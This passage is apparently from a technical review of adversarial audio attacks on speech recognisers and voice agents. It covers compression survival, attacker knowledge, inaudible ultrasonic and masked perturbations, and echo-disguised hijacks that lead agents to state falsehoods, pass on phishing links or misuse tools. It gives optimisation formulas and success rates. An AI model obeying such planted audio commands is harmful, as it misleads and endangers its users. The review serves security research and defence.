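Compression can remove much of a perturbation's effect without restoring the original accuracy. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) reports fewer transcription errors after compression, but still more than for unaltered speech. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested extremely strong compression, MP3 at 8 kilobits per second (kbps). On Whisper, this roughly halved the word error rate under attack, from 38.5% to 19.6%. On the recogniser wav2vec 2.0, the rate rose from 10.1% to 17.5%, because the compression did more damage than the attack. Public platforms normally use much higher bitrates, which sound better and preserve more of a perturbation.

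Other attacks have survived ordinary compression. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) describes a test that uses altered speech to stop automated systems from passing as people, and none of four compression formats removed the alteration effectively. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, jailbreak sounds succeeded in 69.6% of trials on Phi-4-Multimodal both before and after MP3 compression at 128 kbps. MP3 compression made the attacks less successful on two Qwen models, but they still worked in 65.2% and 69.6% of trials after AAC compression at the same bitrate. These rates come from only 23 prompts.

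### Preparing for compression

Roh and colleagues designed their attack to survive compression. They used EnCodec, a neural codec that turns sound into a compact set of numbers and back. Sadasivan and colleagues had found EnCodec the most effective protection against their own attack. Roh and colleagues changed EnCodec's numbers and let its decoder produce the altered sound. They also simulated Opus compression at various bitrates while computing the attack.

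For comparison, they computed ordinary perturbations directly on the samples, with the same preparation for Opus and about the same SNR. The table shows how often Qwen2-Audio gave the attacker's exact reply in 50 banking recordings.

| Compression | Changes to EnCodec's numbers | Changes to the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 64 kbps | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 128 kbps | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 74% | 22% |
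| MP3, 128 kbps | 88% | 24% |
| AAC, 128 kbps | 2% | 0% |

The explanation is that EnCodec's decoder puts most changes at low frequencies, where compression preserves the most detail. In the new attack, 88.4% of the perturbation's energy was below 4 kHz, compared with 70.1% in the ordinary one. Preparing for several bitrates also mattered. In a separate test with music, an attack without that preparation never worked with Opus at 32 kbps or below.

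AAC seriously limits the attack, given how much online video uses that format. It almost completely stopped the attack in banking speech on two of the three models tested. On Qwen2.5-Omni, however, the attack still worked in 54% to 66% of banking recordings and in up to 84% of music recordings, so defenders can't rely on any one format.

The perturbations were also strong, with roughly a quarter of the original sound's power (an SNR of about 5.8 dB). A sound computed for one of the three models didn't work on the other two.

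In these scenarios, unlike AudioHijack's, the attackers supply their whole side of the conversation, so they don't need an unsuspecting user to deliver the sound. In one, the attacker calls a bank's voice agent, and in another, a job applicant speaks to an AI interviewer. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the interview attack produced the desired hiring recommendation in 84% of English recordings but only 21% of Mandarin ones, even before compression.

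Attackers who create their own media, such as someone selling sound effects, don't have to preserve an existing recording, so they can generate new sounds instead. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* does this, producing for example a gunshot that people should still recognise but a model classifies as something else. After the sounds were resampled to 8 kHz, one of the models used to compute them still put about 74% in the attacker's chosen category. Ordinary perturbations lost more of their effect. The attack worked on models that recognise everyday sounds. The paper didn't test speech recognisers, and the method wouldn't suit an attacker who wants to plant a spoken command.

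### Broadcasts that set off real assistants

Incidents outside the laboratory have so far involved plain speech. In January 2017, a television presenter told the story of a six-year-old who had ordered a $162 dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through Amazon's assistant, Alexa. According to the technology site PhoneArena, his words accidentally caused several Echo smart speakers to start placing orders.

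Burger King used the same effect deliberately that April. *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) describes a short commercial in which an employee says, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Google's smart speakers and some Android phones responded by reading out the burger's Wikipedia entry. The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home* called it probably the first advertisement to trigger such devices intentionally. The campaign's Cannes Lions awards entry (2017) says the ad set off thousands of devices, though that is the advertiser's own figure.

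Burger King's ad asked Google Home devices a harmless question, but the assistant took its answer from a Wikipedia entry that strangers could edit. IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices* reports that pranksters listed "toenails" and "cyanide" among the ingredients. If the assistant had also followed instructions on the page, those strangers would have had much more power.

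Google blocked the advertisement in less than three hours, according to a Verge report cited in NDTV's *Burger King's Whopper Ad Triggered Google Home Before Google Pulled the Plug*. The speakers still answered when a person in the room asked the same question. Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) suggests that Google had registered the sound of the clip, as it did for its own commercials. Blocking a clip this way works well against one famous recording, but the company has to know about the recording first.

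These broadcasts reached thousands of living rooms and contained no computed perturbation. Liu and colleagues observe that earlier acoustic attacks typically assumed a silent device and no competing sound. Both conditions are often met when people watch television, which also favoured these broadcasts.

Research has since shown that an attacker can use the target device's own loudspeaker. In a 2022 demonstration known as "Alexa versus Alexa", researchers made an Amazon Echo play spoken commands, for example from an internet radio stream, and then obey them.

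### No known criminal use

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of criminals hiding sound in media to hijack an AI assistant, although a thorough search of incident records might turn one up. Criminals do plant instructions in text. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers. This fits the sceptics' argument that attackers choose the easiest method, since hidden text requires no graphics processor and no knowledge of a model's internals.

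How much the lack of audio cases shows depends on how many attacks would come to light. If the chance that someone recognises and publicises any one attack is *q*, the chance that *n* independent attacks leave no public record is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If *q* is 1%, the chance that no attack is recorded is 37% for 100 attacks and less than 1% for 500. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore fairly good evidence against a large campaign, but weak evidence against a few dozen careful attacks. The true *q* may be lower than 1%, because a user whose assistant says that a recording is empty will probably blame a software fault.

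## How much the attacker must know about the target model

Chen and colleagues needed the model's weights, but they didn't need to know what a user would ask. Anyone can download the weights of Voxtral-Mini or Qwen2-Audio, while Google and OpenAI keep those of Gemini and GPT-4o private. Without the weights, an attacker has to rely on a related open model, on queries to the real service or on ordinary speech.

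### With the target's weights

An attacker with full access to a model can compute one sound and reuse it on many recordings. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, computed short segments to play before a recording. When one 3.2-second segment was played first, Qwen2-Audio returned nothing for 99.9% of a set of English audiobook clips. The segment had the same effect on at least 96.7% of clips from three other English collections. It also worked on 74.0% of German clips and 98.4% of Chinese clips, although the team had computed it using only English recordings.

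A second segment overrode the typed request. Without the segment, the model answered in French about 81% of the time when asked to translate English speech into French. When the segment was added, the model transcribed the English instead, almost as accurately as if the user had asked for a transcript. A third segment made the model return nothing for 92.2% of clips of women speaking but only 14.7% of clips of men.

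Researchers call such sounds universal because one sound works on many recordings, not because it works on many models. Ma and colleagues computed separate segments for Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, and left attacks without access to the weights for later work. They also describe an attacker who can't see inside the deployed model, but their method fits that description only if the attacker can download a copy of the same model.

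An attacker may need to know more than the model's weights. The 3.2-second segment silenced Granite-Speech on 98.5% of clips when the model wrote the most likely token at each step, but on 46.0% when the model compared several candidate outputs. The company running the model chooses which method to use, and an attacker may not know its choice.

### With the encoder alone

Many companies could combine a public encoder with a private language model. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, asked whether an attacker could manage with the encoder. They synthesised a spoken command, recorded the encoder's output for it, and looked for one perturbation that would pull the output for any other recording towards the same values:

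$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big(1-\cos\big(F_t(x+\delta),\,F_t(x_{\text{command}})\big)\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here *F*ₜ is the encoder's output at step *t* and *L* is the number of steps. The language model receives only these outputs, so if they match those of the spoken command closely enough, it cannot distinguish the two recordings.

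The team tested three phrases on Qwen2-Audio, with the perturbation capped at 2% of full scale. They used 1,000 recordings from each of three collections and counted a success only when the model's transcript matched the phrase exactly, except that they accepted some spelling variants of the wake phrase.

| Phrase | Banking queries | Audiobooks | One-second keywords | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
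| Wake phrase | 78.1% | 79.4% | 61.0% | 72.8% |
| Request to unlock a door | 97.7% | 94.5% | 85.5% | 92.6% |
| Threat to delete data | 92.0% | 89.0% | 93.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise of the same amplitude never produced any of the phrases. The method needed about half the memory of an attack on the whole model and ran 3.7 times as fast. At the reported speed, a full run takes about an hour on one graphics card.

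Ziv and colleagues argue that a perturbation of this kind threatens every product that reuses the encoder, but they tested only Qwen2-Audio. They also appear to have used Qwen2-Audio's own version of the encoder, which its developers made by training Whisper's encoder further, so the experiment doesn't show that the public Whisper encoder would have been enough.

The method is also limited because the noise can at best have the same effect as the spoken command, so a model that ignores planted speech should ignore the noise too. AudioHijack avoids this by making the model write the instruction in its own reply, but the attacker then has to work backwards through the language model as well.

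### Why perturbations travel badly between unrelated models

A short calculation shows what transfer depends on. Suppose an attacker computes a small perturbation of size *ε* on model *b* and uses it on model *t*. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, approximate the rise in the target's loss by treating the loss as a straight line near the original recording. If the limit is on the perturbation's total energy, their approximation becomes

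$$L_t(x+\delta_b) - L_t(x) \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla L_t\rVert\cos\theta$$

where ∇*L*ₜ is the gradient of the target's loss and *θ* is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker with the target's own weights gets a cosine of 1. At a cosine of 0.1, a transferred perturbation needs ten times the amplitude, or 20 dB more, for the same effect. Two random directions among 16,000 samples typically have a cosine of about 0.008 in size. Unrelated models do better than chance because they all respond to speech, but nothing forces their gradients to line up.

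Models that share an encoder have a head start. Working backwards from the loss to the samples, the calculation passes through the language model and then the encoder:

$$\nabla_x L = J_F(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_h L$$

Here *h* is the encoder's output and *J* describes how each sample affects it. Two models with the same encoder have the same *J* and differ only in the last factor. An attacker who wants a particular sentence is still less likely to succeed than one who only wants errors, because the perturbation has to push the second model towards the right token at every step.

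Hussain and colleagues report limited transfer of attacks between models that take sound, video and text. Each column of this table is for a perturbation computed on one model, and each row shows the share of correct answers it flipped on one of the three models.

| Model attacked | Computed on VideoLLaMA2 | Computed on Qwen 2.5 Omni | Computed on Qwen 3 Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 10.27% | 1.97% | 1.80% |
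| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 4.61% | 5.10% | 3.80% |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 3.62% | 1.12% | 4.40% |

The table shows the answer-likelihood attack, which was weak even on the model it was made for, so the results are poor evidence for or against transfer. The perturbation computed on VideoLLaMA2 flipped 4.61% of answers on Qwen 2.5 Omni, and the one computed on Qwen 2.5 Omni itself flipped only 5.10%, so an attacker without access to Qwen 2.5 Omni would have done almost as well. But the VideoLLaMA2 perturbation also had about 14 times the power of the soundtrack, and any noise that loud might flip a few percent of answers. A more useful transfer test would have used the perturbations that flipped 89% and 96% of answers on VideoLLaMA2.

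The encoder measurements have the same problem. An encoder attack lowered the similarity between clean and altered outputs to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2, while Hussain and colleagues report 0.75 for the same attack on Qwen 2.5 Omni. But even the attack computed on Qwen 2.5 Omni's own encoder lowered it only to 0.74. They may well be right to conclude that an attacker would have to optimise for each model, but these tables mostly show that the Qwen models were hard to disturb with this method.

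### Relatives of a public model

The evidence is much stronger for attacks on companies that take a public speech recogniser and train it further on their own data. Nafez and colleagues further trained four public models, including two versions of Whisper, for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They computed perturbations on the public originals and never queried the further-trained copies. The copies' average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, nearly as many errors as words. The perturbations were faint, with at most about 1/500 of the speech's power (an SNR of at least 27 dB). The effect persisted even with as much as 1,000 hours of further training data.

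This supports the suspicion Abdullah and colleagues voiced in 2020 about iFlytek and Kaldi, and it weakens the assumption that a private copy is safe because nobody can see its weights. But the attack was untargeted, so the experiment didn't test whether an attacker could insert a command. The attacker also computed a new perturbation for each recording, using the recording itself and its correct transcript. This would suit someone who wants to garble the automatic subtitles of a video they are about to publish, but not someone who wants to disrupt a live conversation.

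A company can make its copy of a public model less vulnerable to perturbations computed on the original. Nafez and colleagues trained copies on such perturbations, added two other measures, and reduced the average word error rate under attack to 27.8%. An attacker who knows the training method can train a substitute the same way and compute perturbations on that. In their tests, these perturbations got past the simpler version of the defence, so the full version includes a component intended to counter this attacker.

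Attacks also transfer between different sizes of the same model. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports that speech altered using the small version of Whisper caused a word error rate of 52.96% in the large version. Here too, the attacker supplied the speech and only had to make the transcript inaccurate.

### Three commercial agents

Chen and colleagues provide the main evidence that targeted perturbations can work against commercial services. They computed altered recordings on open models and sent them to three agents through the companies' programming interfaces. They had local versions of two of the target models, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal-instruct and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini-latest. For the third, Mistral's Voxtral-Small-latest, they used recordings computed on Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a language model with 3 billion parameters instead of 24 billion. The table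 shows how often each agent behaved as the attacker intended.

| Intended behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (local version) | Voxtral-Mini (local version) | Voxtral-Small (shared encoder only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that it can't hear the audio | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Refuse the request | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| State a falsehood | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Pass on a phishing link | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
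| Adopt a strange persona | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Misuse a tool | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The last column separates the encoder from the rest of the model. A perturbation kept much of its effect after the language model behind the encoder changed. It did worst with phishing links, where one wrong character breaks the link, and better with refusals, which a model can phrase in many ways. A 0.41 rate for tool misuse is high enough to matter if the tool can send email.

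The team's results are still too narrow to support the claim that it hijacked commercial systems in general. Two of the agents run models whose weights the attacker could obtain. Hou and colleagues, for instance, list Phi-4-Multimodal-instruct as an open model. Success against these agents shows that a perturbation still works when moved from a laboratory computer to a company's server, where the exact format of the tool instructions was unknown, but it doesn't show that an attacker can do without the weights. The third agent belongs to the same family as the model used for the attack, and Chen and colleagues call transfer across model families insufficient.

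The team also chose the agents' tools, using the same tool definitions and sampling settings as for its local models. A real product would have its own tools, instructions and checks.

Finally, each rate comes from 50 trials that had already succeeded locally. An attacker can test recordings in advance and keep the good ones, but can't select users whose questions suit those recordings. On the local Phi-4-Multimodal, tool attacks worked in about 85% of trials. If the trials that failed locally would also have failed on Microsoft's server, the rate without selection would be 0.85 × 0.58, or about 0.50. The small sample matters more than this modest correction, because a rate of 0.58 from 50 trials has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

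### With queries alone

If no model related to the target is public, an attacker can try to improve a sound by testing versions of it on the service. One second of audio has 16,000 samples, so measuring each one's effect separately would take 16,000 queries for a single small step. Changing many samples at once takes fewer queries, but a commercial service usually returns finished text, not probabilities. Most small improvements leave the text unchanged, so the attacker can't detect them.

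Older attacks guided by a model's responses needed hundreds of thousands of queries. Chen and colleagues list such attacks as future work. Hou and colleagues cite a jailbreak experiment from Peri and colleagues' *SpeechGuard* (2024), in which attacks succeeded 90% of the time with full access to the model and 10% of the time without it.

### With no access at all

An attacker who uses audible sound needs neither the model's weights nor queries to it. Hou and colleagues tested five models by adding sounds to recordings that a user asked about. In one experiment, the user typed a question about a recorded passage from a scientific abstract, and the attacker added a different spoken question on the same subject to the recording. In another, the attacker added a background sound to a recorded conversation, and the user asked where the conversation was taking place. The table shows how often the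 additions succeeded when the model was given no defensive prompt.

| Model | Answered the planted question | Misled by the background sound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 97% | 74% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 90% | 90% |
| SALMONN | 52% | 36% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 8% | 68% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 6% | 81% |

The planted questions show how differently models treat speech inside a recording. But the questions were harmless, and answering one is very different from sending an email. The background sounds are even weaker evidence. In one example, the sound of a flushing toilet changed a model's answer from "office" to "bathroom", which is a reasonable inference from the recording.

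A model that resisted one attack could still be vulnerable to another. Hou and colleagues also added a spoken claim that the voice in a recording set the standard for the top score, then asked models to rate the sound quality. On their index, 1 means the claim had no effect and 0 means a degraded recording scored as well as a clean one. Qwen-omni-turbo, which had ignored 92% of the planted questions, scored 0.04, while SALMONN scored 0.99. Among the five models, those better at following instructions were generally easier to mislead with planted questions, but five is too few to establish a rule.

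Yang and colleagues tested overlapping speech, harmful background sounds and dangerous dialogues on larger models, again without access to their internals.

| Model | Harmful speech overlapping harmless speech | Harmful sound behind harmless speech | Dangerous dialogue with an innocent-looking question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.25% | 88.56% | 63.93% |
| GPT-4o | 73.00% | 99.58% | 53.67% |
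| Qwen3-Omni | 49.25% | 93.17% | 84.82% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 100.00% | 100.00% | 96.48% |

The first two columns show how often a model approved a harmful recording, not how often it obeyed one. Qwen2-Audio approved every harmful recording, but it also approved nearly 99% of the harmless ones, so the attacker's mixing may have had no effect.

The dialogue test comes closer to making a model do something harmful, but it also depends on a typed question about the dangerous material. In a comparison on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a harmful request succeeded 57.96% of the time as text alone, 65.03% as speech alone, and 78.58% when split between a dialogue and a typed question. Much of the weakness was therefore present without sound, and a third party who controls only the sound would have to wait for a user to ask the right question.

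### Closed voice models in 2026

Two studies from 2026 tested planted speech on newer closed models and got very different results. Liu and colleagues mixed disguised commands into a user's speech and gave the audio to agents with more than 50 simulated tools, for tasks ranging from home control to finance. Many of the commands opened with words that imitated a system notice or a change of task. The commands succeeded in an average of 69.10% of trials on Gemini 3 Pro. Zhang and colleagues planted spoken instructions that worked in only 1.3% of trials on GPT-Audio-Mini and 15.8% on Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus.

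The models differ, but whether the user speaks or types probably matters too. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the user spoke, so the agent's instructions came from the same recording as the attack. Zhang and colleagues put the trusted instructions in text and used speech only for the untrusted document, which helped distinguish the two. If this explanation is right, planted speech is a greater danger to an assistant that people talk to than to one that summarises files on typed request. The 97% result for GPT-4o-audio-preview doesn't fully fit this explanation, since that user also typed, but it concerned an older model and a harmless question.

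Each study's figure also has a caveat. Liu and colleagues warn that a call to a simulated tool doesn't prove a real product would carry out the same action. They tried selected attacks on a commercial phone with a built-in agent, the Doubao AI Smartphone, and reported their findings to the companies concerned. Zhang and colleagues read out fixed wordings designed for text, and an attacker who rewrote them for speech might do better. Repeated attempts would also help an attacker. If attempts were independent, five tries at a 15.8% success rate would give a 58% chance of at least one success, compared with about 6% at 1.3%.

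In their perturbation studies, Chen and colleagues, Ziv and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues didn't test a computed sound on Gemini or GPT-Audio. The results from Voxtral-Small suggest that such a sound would have a fair chance of working if either model shared an encoder with a publicly downloadable model. If their encoders aren't related to any public encoder, the attacker would have to rely on trial and error or plain speech.

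## Whether people nearby would notice

An attacker who uses plain speech doesn't need to know anything about the model, but anyone in the room can hear the attack. Computed sounds are often designed to go unnoticed. People may miss a sound because it is outside the range of human hearing, because a louder sound masks it, or because they mistake it for something ordinary, such as an echo or a car horn. A sound can also go unnoticed because nobody is listening.

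### Sounds too high to hear

People can't hear a 25 kHz tone, and a model that takes 16 kHz audio can't receive one. Ultrasonic attacks work because of a flaw in the microphone. An ideal microphone would produce a voltage proportional to the air pressure *s*. A real one adds a little of the pressure squared:

$$v = a\,s + b\,s^2$$

The attacker plays an ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall with the waveform of a spoken command, *m*:

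$$s(t) = \big(1+m(t)\big)\cos(2\pi f t)$$

Squaring this gives

$$s^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+m)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1+m)^2\cos(4\pi f t)$$

The first term expands to ½ + *m* + ½*m*², which is a constant, the command itself and a distorted copy of the command. The second term lies around twice the carrier's frequency, and the device filters it out along with the original ultrasound. The microphone has turned the ultrasound into speech below 8 kHz, which the recogniser transcribes like any other.

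The squared term also limits the range. In open space, doubling the distance halves the pressure of the ultrasound, which cuts the amplitude of the recovered command to a quarter. That is a loss of 12 dB, compared with 6 dB for an audible sound. Air also absorbs ultrasound more strongly than audible sound. Turning up the volume helps only until distortion in the loudspeaker makes the command audible in the room.

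In 2017, DolphinAttack used this effect to give silent commands to assistants including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. Its range varied from about 2 cm to 1.75 m, depending on the device. The laboratory version used a signal generator and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, and a portable version used a smartphone with a small amplifier and an ultrasonic transducer. In 2023, NUIT ("near-ultrasound inaudible trojan") removed the need for special equipment by using frequencies near the upper limit of hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can play. The victim's phone or computer plays the sound, for instance from a video, and a microphone in the same device or one nearby picks it up. When the loudspeaker and microphone are in the same phone, the sound travels only a few centimetres.

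Neither method works on a file that goes straight to a model. A file sampled at 16 kHz contains nothing above 8 kHz. A 48 kHz file can hold ultrasound, but software filters it out when converting the file to 16 kHz, and there is no microphone to shift the command down to audible frequencies first. Chen and colleagues supplied their AudioHijack attack as files, and it alters the part of the recording that people can hear, so press reports that call it ultrasonic are mistaken.

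### Sounds hidden under louder ones

A loud sound makes the ear less sensitive to quieter sounds close to it in pitch, both while it plays and for a short time afterwards. This effect, called masking, extends further towards higher pitches than towards lower ones. For example, a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz can hide a 30 dB tone at 1,100 Hz that would be easy to hear in a silent room.

Engineers have models that calculate, for each moment and each frequency *k*, how loud an added sound could be before a typical listener heard it. Call this masking threshold *H*(*k*), and let *S*(*k*) be the level of the perturbation. The attacker adds a penalty to the usual loss:

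$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{chosen}}\big) + \alpha\sum_k \max\big(S(k)-H(k),\,0\big)$$

The penalty is zero while the perturbation stays below the threshold, so the computation can make large changes under loud parts of the recording but must leave quiet parts nearly untouched. A plain cap on each sample allows the same change everywhere, including in pauses, where people hear it most easily.

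In 2019, Schönherr and colleagues used thresholds of this kind to attack the speech recogniser Kaldi. They ran a MUSHRA listening test, in which people score the quality of several versions of a recording, with the unaltered original hidden among them. *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) reports that the altered versions scored considerably lower than the clean ones. Listeners could evidently hear a difference, although a lower quality score doesn't mean they suspected an attack.

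Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) note in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted* that people could easily identify the perturbations in earlier targeted attacks on speech recognisers. They used auditory masking to make perturbations they call "effectively imperceptible", and confirmed this in a human study.

A later test, in *AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023), was less favourable. The researchers followed Qin's method and played the resulting clips to 30 volunteers, along with clean recordings and simpler attacks. Each volunteer scored every clip from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be an altered, noisy example. The researchers summarised the scores as an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where listeners pass altered clips as clean as often as they flag clean clips as altered. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 0.

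The equal error rate was 0.07 for attacks that capped the change to each sample and 0.06 for attacks that penalised its overall size. Masking raised it to 0.28, which the paper calls excellent stealthiness, but listeners were still right about 72% of the time. When the attacker also had to get past a filter that strips out inaudible sound, the perturbation had to become audible, and the error rate fell back to 0.07.

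Masking hides attacks better in songs and soundtracks than in voice messages, because speech is full of short silences where no other sound covers the attack. In measurements by Chen and colleagues, masked attacks on music had an SNR above 21 dB and a predicted quality score near 4 out of about 4.5.

Background noise can also mask an attack, but the attacker doesn't control it. *PhantomSound* (2023) played short, speech-like perturbations at 60 dB. This was about 20 dB above the background noise in an apartment (39.8 dB) and 19 dB above it in a laboratory (41.2 dB), but only 2 dB above it outdoors (58 dB), where the paper notes that people may find the perturbation hard to perceive. The same noise makes the attack less reliable, so the paper suggests playing the perturbation louder outdoors, which would make it easier to notice.

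Kwon, Park and Jo (2024), in *Silent-Hidden-Voice Attack on Speech Recognition System*, tried to do without a masking sound. They designed a hidden voice that a speech recogniser transcribes as a chosen phrase but that people hear as silence. Whether people would still hear silence presumably depends on the playback volume.

### Echoes, car horns and songs

People may not be alarmed by a change they can hear if it sounds like a normal part of the audio. Most indoor recordings contain an echo, and AdvReverb and AudioHijack, which share two authors, both disguise the attack as an echo.

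Instead of adding a perturbation to the recording, AudioHijack cuts the recording into short pieces and gives each its own computed echo:

$$\hat{x}_k = x_k * \delta_k$$

Here *x*ₖ is one piece of the recording and *δ*ₖ is a short pattern of echoes. Each pattern starts as a real room impulse response, which the computation then adjusts. A penalty keeps the result close to what the original room would have produced. Software blends the edges of the pieces to avoid clicks and restores the original loudness.

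An added echo should be harder to notice than added noise. Pauses stay quiet apart from the fading tail of the last sound, and most of the echo's energy is at pitches already present in the recording. In Chen and colleagues' spectrograms, added perturbations leave irregular high-frequency traces, which listeners tend to hear as electronic noise, while the echo version looks much like ordinary reverberation.

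The AudioHijack experiments involved no human subjects. The best evidence on how such an echo sounds comes from the AdvReverb listening test, in which the equal error rate was 0.37, or 0.22 when the attacker also prepared for the filter. People therefore found these echoes harder to identify than masked noise. However, the clean clips also had a natural echo, so the test shows that people struggle to tell a malicious echo from a real one, but not that they would overlook an echo in a podcast that normally has little. AdvReverb also attacked smaller systems that spot keywords, identify speakers or transcribe speech. Making a language model write a whole sentence may require a more noticeable change.

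An attack can also be disguised as an everyday noise. *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers* (2019) noted that earlier audio attacks had not tried to make the perturbation fit its surroundings, for instance by sounding like birdsong. In *AdvWave*, Kang, Xu and Li (2025) applied a similar idea to jailbreaks, leaving the spoken request unchanged and adding a short computed noise after it. Without further guidance the noise sounded "screechy", so they used an audio-language model to classify it and rewarded noise labelled as a car horn, a dog bark or an air conditioner.

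The paper says that both its measurements and human judges found the result indistinguishable from natural sounds. Its main score is weaker evidence than that suggests. The score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1: one based on the strength of the noise, one on the similarity of the spectrograms and one on human ratings. It averaged 0.713 over three models. If the first two numbers were perfect, the human rating would be

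$$3 \times 0.713 - 2 \approx 0.14$$

Given this average, the human rating could therefore be anywhere from 0.14 to 1. The classifier also can't replace a human listener, because a sound computed to make one model classify it as a car horn may not sound like a car horn to a person. Even a convincing horn would attract more attention in a bedroom than on a street.

Music is a more flexible disguise because people expect songs to contain odd sounds. Vadillo and Santana describe two earlier studies that hid commands in songs and questioned people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Almost nobody heard speech, but a considerable share noticed an abnormal noise. That might be good enough for an attacker, since listeners are more likely to blame the recording than to unplug the smart speaker.

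### What the distortion measures miss

Listening tests are slow, so papers often rely on calculated measures such as signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). SNR counts every difference between two recordings equally, whether or not a listener would hear it, so it can be a poor guide to whether people nearby would notice an attack.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) doesn't reliably show whether people would notice a change to a recording. Flipping the sign of every sample produces a recording that, on its own, sounds the same as the original. But the difference between the two versions is twice the original, with four times its power, so the SNR is −6 dB. Anybody would hear a beep lasting a twentieth of a second in a ten-second recording if it were as strong as the speech around it. Averaged over the whole recording, however, the beep has only 1/200 of the original's power, which gives a much better SNR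 of 23 dB.

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) reflects human hearing more closely. It lines up the two recordings and predicts how listeners would rate the quality, on a scale from about 1 to 4.5. It was built for speech, and the AdvReverb paper advises caution with its scores for music. PESQ also predicts how good a recording sounds, not how suspicious it sounds, so a crackling telephone line gets a low score even though it wouldn't normally worry listeners.

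Other measures compare spectrograms or summaries of them. Mel cepstral distortion (MCD) measures how much the overall shape of the spectrum has changed, and a lower figure means a smaller change. Hussain and colleagues used LPIPS, which compares images, on pictures of the sound, even though a change that looks small in a spectrogram can still be easy to hear. All these measures need a reference recording, and the choice of reference can decide the result. The AdvReverb paper gives figures for the same attacks on speech against two references:

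| Measure | Compared with the original recording | Compared with the original plus a natural echo |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | below −4 dB | 18.7 to 30.3 dB |
| PESQ | below 1.90 | 3.11 to 3.82 |
| MCD | 6.51 to 9.78 dB | 1.76 to 3.20 dB |

The change has more than twice the power of the original when measured against the untouched recording, but looks tiny when measured against the echoed copy. Neither column is enough to tell whether people would notice. The figure in the left column overstates how noticeable the change is, because an ordinary echo alters the waveform a great deal while sounding mild. The figure in the right column leaves out the echo itself, which a listener may hear.

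AudioHijack's average SNRs of 28.6 dB and above belong in the right-hand column, because Chen and colleagues measured them against an echoed reference. They call this a fair comparison, and it does isolate the malicious part of the change. But they compared those figures with 22 to 27 dB for the better of two additive attacks, which added no echo, so only AudioHijack's figures leave out part of the change. The comparison of PESQ scores for speech, 3.16 for AudioHijack and 2.23 for that additive attack, has the same problem.

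Measures of distortion can miss the most obvious sign of a spoken attack, which is the words themselves. Chen and Ghadiyaram judged stealth by how much their false speech raised the soundtrack's level and changed the spread of energy in its spectrum. Saying a phrase four times gave them the best balance between effect and stealth. It cut Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy to 42.2% on questions about the sound and 60.1% on questions about the picture, with only a small rise in level. But a person who hears a voice name the wrong object four times will still notice it.

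*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) compared such measures with human ratings on a larger scale. Its 200 volunteers, 50 of them with a musical background, compared altered ten-second clips with the originals. At least five people rated each of the 18,000 pairs, which covered six types of perturbation. The researchers concluded that existing measures did not match human judgement well enough, and trained a model on the ratings to match it more closely.

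### What listeners heard

Vadillo and Santana ran the clearest test of the usual limits on how loud a perturbation can be. They attacked a system that recognises single spoken commands, using the same perturbation for every recording of a given word. Earlier papers had treated a perturbation as acceptable if its loudest point was at least 32 dB below that of the recording. For most words, more than 90% of the altered speech clips met this standard.

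Eighteen people then took an ABX test. They heard a clean clip, an altered one, and a third that matched one of the two, and said which it matched. They were right 97.2% of the time with quiet recordings, 91.7% with medium ones, and 55.6% with loud ones, which is close to guessing. A perturbation that met the standard could be obvious or inaudible depending on how loudly the recorded person spoke.

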